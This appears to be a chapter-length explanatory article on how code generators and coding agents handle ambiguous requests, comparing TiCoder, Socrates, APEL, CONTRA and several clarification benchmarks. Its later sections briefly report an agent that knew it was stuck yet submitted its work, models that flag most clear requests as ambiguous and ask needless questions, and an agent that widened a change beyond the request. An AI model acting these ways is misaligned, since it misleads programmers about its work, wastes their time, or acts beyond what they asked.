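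Participants who answered the tests correctly had three or four programs left instead of five, but this alone doesn't explain the result, because random guessing would improve only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task and gave them something to run.

The study favoured TiCoder because the researchers chose tests that were certain to catch one or two of the buggy programs, whereas in practice a test may catch none. Lahiri's later article describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from universities. The participants also judged programs for tasks that somebody else had set, so the study shows that tests help people check code against a description, but not how well tests help people work out what they want.

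One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 as its output correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the output, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would have approved a test that wrongly gave 3.

This is a real risk, because models often get the expected output wrong. *Nexus* (2025) reports that in the faulty tests GPT-4.1-nano wrote for HumanEval, the expected output was at fault in 89% of cases and the input in 11%. The participants caught the wrong outputs they saw, such as in a test that accepted "Hello_world" as lowercase, but that mistake is easier to spot than the 3.

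### Questions about a whole class of inputs

A test specifies the output for only one input. Approving `[2, 3]` as the shared elements of two lists doesn't show how the program should handle duplicates, because neither list contains any. The test can also be too strict, because it rules out a program that returns `[3, 2]` even if the user doesn't care about the order.

Socrates, the system from Barnaby and colleagues, has the user choose a rule that covers many inputs. One of their example questions concerns a program that summarises a table. If the table has several rows for the same user, should the program return:

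- one row per user,
- one row per user and date, or
- one row per original record?

If Ada has two records on Monday and one on Tuesday, these options return one, two and three rows respectively. The user doesn't have to know how the program groups the data or work out the rest of the table.

The part of the question that describes the input is a precondition, which in this example is that some user has several rows. Each option is a postcondition, a statement about the output. A program belongs to an option if its output satisfies the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition. Socrates only uses questions for which every candidate program belongs to exactly one option. When the user chooses an option, Socrates keeps the programs that belong to it and discards the rest.

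To compare questions, Barnaby and colleagues define disambiguation power, the share of candidates that a question is certain to eliminate whatever the answer:

$$\text{disambiguation power} = 1 - \frac{\text{programs in the largest group}}{\text{all programs}}$$

Suppose there are ten programs. A question that splits them into groups of 4, 3 and 3 has a power of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, so any answer removes at least six. A split of 8, 1 and 1 has a power of 0.2. If each program is equally likely to be the right one, the first question leaves 3.4 programs on average and the second leaves 6.6. A question with two options can't have a power above 0.5, but one with three options can reach two thirds.

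The measure counts every program equally, however likely it is to be right. If eight of the ten candidates are variations on an implausible reading, it could waste a question on splitting those eight evenly, even though the user is unlikely to want any of them. Weighting each program by its probability of being right would avoid this, if the probabilities were reliable.

A question can also be powerful but hard to understand, so Socrates lowers a question's score for each condition it includes. Socrates first looks for a short precondition under which many pairs of programs differ. It then groups the programs by what they do in that situation, merges the groups into three or four of similar size, and finds the shortest statement that separates each group from the others. GPT-4o translates these logical statements into English. Nothing checks the translation, but Barnaby and colleagues consider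 mistakes unlikely because the logic uses a small, fixed vocabulary.

The resulting questions can be more concrete than the one about users and dates. In another example, three programs all add a column of sums to a table. One keeps every row, one first removes rows that start with a negative number, and one first removes rows that start with zero. Socrates describes a table with two rows, one starting with −1 and the other with 0, and offers these options:

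- the output has two rows,
- it has one row, which starts with 0, or
- it has one row, which starts with −1.

This is close to a TiCoder test, except that the second column can contain anything and the options leave out the sums, which are the same in all three programs. The user only has to think about how the candidates differ, which is what one participant in the Copilot study had asked for.

### A perfect score, with perfect answers

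Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: 80 on reshaping tables, 15 on restructuring JSON data, 37 on editing batches of images and 25 on searching for images. Socrates found the intended program every time. Two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and JSON tasks, respectively. A third, SmartLabel, succeeded on 85.5% of the image tasks. Barnaby and colleagues report that the earlier methods failed on at most 36% of tasks, but SampleSy's 62.7% success rate on JSON implies a failure rate of 37.3%.

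The earlier methods ask for the correct output on inputs from a fixed collection (75 inputs for tables). Once the remaining programs agree on the whole collection, the method returns one of them at random, even though they may differ on other inputs. Socrates compares the programs' logic instead, so it can find differences that no input in a collection would show.

The 100% result mainly confirms that Socrates works as designed within the time limit. Every list of candidates included the intended program, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Barnaby and colleagues prove that Socrates always finds the right program under those two conditions.

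They also ran a study with 18 computer science students. Each student worked in three of the four domains, completing one task with Socrates and one with an earlier method in each domain. The earlier methods required students to produce an output, for example by typing a table or marking the right objects in a photo.

| Domain | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, producing outputs | Socrates questions per task |
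|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 4.4 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 5.6 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 4.1 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 4.0 |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | – |

Overall, students answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately, a difference of 24 percentage points. They spent about the same time on both kinds of question, except for tables, where multiple choice was 38 seconds faster per question.

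The study changed two things at once, because Socrates asks about general rules and also lets people choose an answer instead of constructing one. Many of the mistakes came from constructing answers. One student miscounted messages while filling in a table, and others overlooked a blurry bicycle in the background of a photo. TiCoder's users likewise did better at judging an output than at supplying one. Offering several finished outputs for one concrete input would also have removed much of the work of constructing an answer, so comparing Socrates with that format would show whether general rules have any advantage of their own.

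Even 88.5% accuracy may be too low, because a task takes several questions and one wrong answer discards the intended program. If mistakes are independent and a task needs the average number of questions, a student would finish a table task without a mistake about 75% of the time, and a JSON task about 25% of the time. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how often real users would get the right program.

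Socrates also needs more tooling than TiCoder. For each domain, somebody has to provide a generator of candidate programs, a way to analyse what they do, and an initial vocabulary for describing inputs and outputs. The programs are written in small special-purpose languages, and the analysis covers only a limited number of loop iterations. A function like `serialize_data`, which calls a library and may depend on other files, would be much harder to analyse.

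Comparing programs by running them is easier than analysing them. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs programs for general Python tasks, and keeps a question only if programs written for its two possible answers produce different outputs. This method doesn't need a special language, but it can't guarantee finding every difference, since the inputs tried may miss one.

### Allowing for a wrong answer

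TiCoder and Socrates treat every answer as correct. If a user wrongly approves 3 as the smallest missing number, TiCoder discards every correct program, and no later answer can restore them. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and recommend letting users skip a test they're unsure about.

Zhong and colleagues' system, APEL, lowers the probability of programs that conflict with an answer but doesn't delete them. Suppose programs that keep duplicates have a total probability of 60% and programs that drop them have 40%. The user picks `[2]`, and the system assumes that people pick the right output 90% of the time. The probability that the user wants duplicates dropped becomes

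$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

Deleting the other programs would have made it 100%. If the first answer was a mistake and the user answers the next such question the other way, the figure returns to 40% and the system can ask again. Keeping them means the system asks extra questions when the first answer was right.

APEL was designed to let people who can't program label database queries. Codex writes the candidate queries, and APEL searches for a small database on which the most likely ones give different results. It shows the user the database with up to six possible results and a "none of the above" option. Keeping the database small greatly reduces the work involved. In a simulation, APEL's databases contained about ten records in total per request, while the benchmark's own sample databases averaged over 33,000.

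Eleven non-programmers used APEL on 240 requests. Their combined answers selected the correct query for 75% of requests, the same as the database experts who had originally labelled the benchmark, while Codex's top choice was correct for 59%. Combining answers helped because several people's answers can outweigh one person's mistake, which isn't possible for a programmer working alone. In the simulation with perfect answers, accuracy rose from 72% to 91% with an average of 1.8 questions. The maximum possible was 94%, because the remaining requests had no correct candidate.

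### From tests to formal specifications

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into statements that a computer can check, and he places tests at one end of its range. In his example, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list and wants to drop every number that appears more than once.

| Kind of specification | What it might require | How a computer uses it |
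|---|---|---|
| Test | For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, return `[1, 3, 4]` | Runs one input |
| Code contract | Every number in the result appears once in the input | Checks each call as the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same, for all possible inputs | Proves it without running the program |
| Special-purpose language | A complete description of the function | Generates the code from it |

Each step covers more behaviour and takes more effort. Tests and code contracts work in ordinary languages such as Python, whereas logical contracts need languages built for proofs, such as Dafny. At the last step, a system called 3DGen has turned written standards for 20 network formats into descriptions from which software generates provably correct code for reading those formats. Lahiri suggests starting with low-effort tests where a request is most likely to be ambiguous and adding stronger specifications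 where reliability matters more.

A proof only establishes that the code meets the specification, which may be wrong. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because what they want exists only in their mind. Even experts find specifications difficult to check. His own code contract for removing duplicates requires that every number in the result appear exactly once in the input, and that every number appearing exactly once in the input be in the result. For the list in the table, the result `[1, 1, 3, 4]` meets both conditions but contains a duplicate.

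He describes a similar gap in a Dafny specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. It required the result to have no duplicates and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also needed to require the result to contain every shared element.

Automatic checks can find gaps like this if some trusted tests are available. A sound specification accepts the correct output of every test, and a complete one rejects wrong outputs. To measure completeness, the software changes the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Changing `[2, 3]` to an empty list would have exposed the weak specification.

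Models can already write many specifications well. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the generated preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to expert ones for 106 of 110 programs. The tool that checked the proofs accepted some postconditions that were too weak, but tests revealed them. Another danger is that a specification follows a faulty program instead of the written requirement, so the program passes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a category for such specifications.

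Showing users the formal text is unlikely to solve this. *STL* (2023) tested people, some with no training in formal methods, on temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. It concludes that such specifications aren't naturally readable, and the experts among the participants overestimated how readable they were. Tests give users a way to check a specification they can't read. Someone who has never seen Dafny can still tell that an empty list is the wrong answer for the shared elements of `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`.

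## When is a question worth the interruption?

Phrases, docstrings and tests all take some of the programmer's attention. An agent working on a large task could ask about hundreds of details, so it has to decide which ones to raise.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a built-in tool for this called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each use of the tool puts one to four questions to the user, with two to four options per question. The model writes both the questions and the options. An application can add an "Other" choice for typed answers, and some questions let the user select several options. For `serialize_data`, the user might see:

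```
What should serialize_data return?
1. JSON text
2. XML text for legacy "v1" clients
3. Other (type your own answer)
```

The agent pauses until it gets an answer, so a ten-second question can delay the work by an hour if the programmer has just gone to lunch. Questions are especially common in plan mode, before the agent has proposed any changes. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job, can't use the question tool, so they can't ask the user directly about gaps they find.

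### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops, using 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The other common reasons were to gather test results or diagnostic information, to request passwords or access, and to get approval for an action.

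The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by Cosmic, a software company. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. A Claude model also sorted the reasons into categories.

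These figures don't measure how many questions the agent should have asked but didn't. However, users said they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and a well-timed question might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary.

Most decisions never reach the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions, users made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Few people would want to approve every variable name. But an agent can mistake the choice between JSON and XML for an execution detail when an old client depends on the format.

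### Two kinds of error

An agent can stay silent about a real ambiguity and build the wrong thing, or it can ask a question nobody needed. Two measures capture these errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions that hit a real gap}}{\text{questions asked}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps found}}{\text{gaps in the request}}$$

An agent that never asks has a recall of zero. One that asks about everything may find every gap, but its precision will be terrible. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

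$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but F1 is only 14.5% because it stays closer to the lower number.

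F1 ignores how serious each error is. Suppose a question takes one minute and a wrong reading wastes 20. Under the expected-cost rule for offering a list, a question that is sure to get the right answer is worth asking whenever the agent's best guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In that case, an agent should accept many needless questions to avoid one silent mistake.

### Making gaps by deleting text

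To measure recall, researchers need to know where the gaps are. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students created the gaps by removing one to three details from each programming-contest problem. They wrote a key question and an answer for each deletion. Of the 419 tasks, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three, for a total of 690 gaps.

For example, the instruction "Output the square of A + B" could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. For A = 2 and B = 3, these give 25 and 7.

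At each step, the model either asks one question or writes the program. GPT-4o judges whether the question matches one of the key questions. If it does, the model receives the deleted information. Otherwise it gets a standard reply that there is no ambiguity on that point.

The 2024 and 2025 models that Fang and colleagues tested mostly asked too few questions. The tasks need an average of about 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions missed the gaps in the tasks. On tasks with two gaps, the best model found both only 8% of the time. Extra reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning switched on.

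In some of these cases, though, the models may have been right not to ask. In one of the paper's examples, a program handles up to 100 instructions for a stack of 100 cards, and the deleted sentence is a guarantee that the stack is never empty when a card has to come off. A reader can work that out from the two numbers. In another, the task is to find a shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same backwards) that begins with a given string. A worked example was deleted, but the word "shortest" is still there. The models wrote wrong programs in both cases, but the errors seem to come more from careless reading than from missing information. If other gaps are like these, the benchmark penalises models for not asking questions whose answers are already in the text.

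### Two answers, six programs

CONTRA, a later system from the same group, tries to ask more questions without asking needless ones. Fang and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A model writes questions about the request, each with two plausible answers. It works in rounds, partly with the earlier questions in view and partly without them, and stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new.
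2. **Drop settled questions.** The model removes questions that don't concern required behaviour. It also removes any that the request already answers, but only if it can quote text that supports one answer and rules out the other.
3. **Test the answers.** The model writes three programs for each answer, and the software runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input, counting an output only when two of the three programs agree on it.
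4. **Choose or stop.** After each reply, the model picks the next question that still needs an answer, or stops. It can ask at most five.

For "the square of A + B", suppose the three programs for the first answer all return 25 on the inputs 2 and 3, while those for the second return 7, 7 and 8 because one has a bug. The software compares 25 with the majority result, 7, and keeps the question because they differ. It would drop a question about whether to read the numbers together or one at a time, because both sets of programs would print the same result.

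Unlike ClarifyGPT, CONTRA tells the model which answer to implement, so it can get an XML program even from a model that would otherwise always produce JSON. CONTRA still depends on the model to generate the question.

The third step checks whether the answers matter, but not how likely each one is. In the earlier example of an empty `save_settings` beside a function that reads JSON, the file doesn't strictly rule out XML, and the two answers lead to different outputs. The question would pass the test even if 98% of programmers wanted JSON. With the times above, guessing would waste an average of 0.4 minutes, while asking would take one minute. Only the last step, which relies on the model's judgement, could filter this question out.

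### What the extra questions gained

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods. Direct prompting lets the model decide whether to ask or write code, and Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this decision. The first three columns of figures are for GPT-5.5. The last averages the results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Precision | Recall | pass@1 | Average F1 |
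|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 59% | 15% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 34% | 20% | 63.7% | 27% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20% | 29% | 64.0% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 64.6% | 41% |

CONTRA had the best F1 by a wide margin for all four models, but its average recall was 38%, so it missed most of the key questions. It had found some of them earlier but dropped them in the final step, which keeps at most five questions. That step raised precision from 22% to 45% but lowered average recall by 12 points, from about 50%.

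The behaviour test also discards useful questions. For GPT-5-mini, switching it off raised recall from 35% to 39% but cut precision from 36% to 28%. Skipping the check for whether the text already answers a question cut precision further, to 26%.

Finding more gaps hardly improved the programs. The published percentages fit whole numbers only if these runs covered about 463 gaps and 328 programs, fewer than the full benchmark. On that basis, GPT-5.5 asked 118 questions with direct prompting and 339 with CONTRA. With the 221 extra questions, it found 100 more gaps but produced only seven more correct programs, a difference small enough to be luck. If each question takes a minute to answer, the extra questions save time only if a wrong program wastes more than about half an hour.

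The small gain has several possible explanations. GPT-5.5 may often guess the deleted detail correctly, particularly since the original problems are public and could be in its training data. It may fail some problems even with that detail. Some of the supposed gaps may not be real ones. Whatever the reasons, a question can match an annotator's list without changing the finished program, so precision and recall are a poor substitute for measuring the benefit to the user.

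Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands. All three ran the same small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the comparison did not include any Claude model.

| System, all with Qwen3.8-27B | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clear tasks with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% | 10.6% | 32.5% |
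| CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 5.0% |

CONTRA found about three times as many gaps as Claude Code without interrupting users more often on clear tasks. This is weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves for most people, because whether it asks a question depends largely on the model it runs.

### Asking about real projects

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas an agent in a real project can often find the answer itself. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from Python projects. GPT-4o cut each issue down to a vague summary. The agent worked from the summary, and a second copy of GPT-4o, given the full text, played the user.

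When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more issues than from the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue. The gain would probably be smaller for ordinary vague reports, which tend to keep more error messages and code than these summaries did. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which many people who report bugs don't know.

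Agents did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or a summary of it. They allowed questions in one prompt and called them critical to success in another.

| Model | Needless questions, allowed | Missed gaps, allowed | Needless questions, urged | Missed gaps, urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
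| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

"Needless questions" is the share of full issues on which the agent asked anyway, and "missed gaps" is the share of summaries on which it didn't ask. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama, the stronger prompt mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models are now old, but the pattern is a reason to be wary of adding a line to the prompt to fix an agent that doesn't ask questions.

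The better agents also read the code before asking. When agents had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four per issue and Qwen 3 Coder six, but they got about the same amount of information. Qwen sometimes asked about details it could have found in the project. The most useful questions were about what the program should do, which is also what users are most likely to know.

### "Is this request ambiguous?"

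Older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, reported far too much ambiguity when asked outright whether a request was ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on clear programming tasks and on versions rewritten to be ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged more than 96% of the ambiguous requests in most groups, but the models' precision stayed around 50%, meaning that about half of the requests they flagged were clear.

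In one group of requests, Claude 3.5 had a precision of 50.8% and a recall of 97.0% at flagging ambiguous ones. If that group had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, the model must also have flagged about 94% of the clear ones. Flagging every request would do nearly as well. The models were also much worse at pointing to the unclear words than at flagging a request as ambiguous.

So the same kind of model asks too few questions unprompted and reports too many problems when told to look for them. Almost any short request leaves something open, so these reports are often correct, but they don't help an agent decide which open point is worth a minute of the user's time.

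Some labels in the test are debatable too. One request is to "return the product of the digits" of a number, but the intended function multiplies only the odd digits. For 3526, that gives 15 instead of 180. Hardly any programmer would think to ask about odd digits, and an agent that did would usually be wasting the user's time.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss gaps in the request that it can only discover later. Trinh and colleagues built 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five of these gaps. For instance, a user might ask for "quick pit stops" from a motor-racing database that doesn't define "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the task description alone. This supports having the agent read first and ask afterwards, as it does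 in plan mode.

Even with exploration, agents asked too little. Given all the missing information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for the information, it solved 39.3% and 9.4%. The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass, as in TiGanEval, and because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing.

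In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If *p* is the chance of hitting a gap, the expected reward for asking is

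$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is above 25%. A further reward at the end for the share of gaps found makes asking worthwhile at even lower odds. After training, the model had better precision and recall and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks. A company could adjust the two numbers to match the cost of interrupting its own staff.

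### Clients who answer, and answers that don't help

The clearest evidence for current models comes from *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, but only before it started coding. The table shows the share of jobs on which the finished software passed every test.

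| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped far more here than on the contest problems. One reason is that the tests depended on details the agent couldn't guess, such as how the client wanted to start the program or what its output should look like. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the jobs after asking questions. Every agent was instructed to clarify critical details, so these scores show how much questions can help but not whether an agent would choose to ask them.

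Agents can also misunderstand the answers they get. Across the nine models, they misstated 2.8 to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. The simulated client was unusually helpful, since a second model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it.

A question is worth less when the user is less helpful. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated different kinds of user for 341 projects, including games and websites. Conversations with expert users were short and productive, while those with vague users took many rounds and yielded little. The models that asked the best questions didn't necessarily write the best requirement documents. Running a model inside a coding agent improved its questions but not its documents.

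### Deciding first and reporting afterwards

An agent can also make a choice, finish the work and then tell the programmer what it chose. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA for Claude Code that does this. After the agent finishes, a second model reviews the request and the changed code without reading the agent's report. It lists what the request left open, what the agent did and what else the agent could have done.

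In one example, a programmer asked an agent to "Add Brotli decoding support" to a Python library for fetching web pages. Brotli is a compression format. The agent wrote code that accepts every format a supporting library can handle, including zstd, although the programmer had mentioned only Brotli. The review listed this choice and produced a test that passes with the agent's version and fails with a Brotli-only version. The programmer can keep that test as a record of the decision.

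On 40 small changes to real projects, the review and the agent's own reports together identified 262 decisions, 116 of which appeared only in the review. The share of decisions in the agent's final message that included the gap, the choice and an alternative rose from 3% to 46%. But 262 decisions is more than six per change, so the list needs careful ranking to be readable. Nobody measured whether developers read the reports or caught more mistakes with them.

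In the Brotli example, the report appeared about 130 seconds after the request and 90 seconds after the code. The programmer can read it at a convenient moment, and the agent never has to wait. This works for choices that are easy to reverse, but not for a function like `clean_old_records` if the agent also runs it, because the records may be gone by the time the programmer reads that the function deletes them instead of archiving them.
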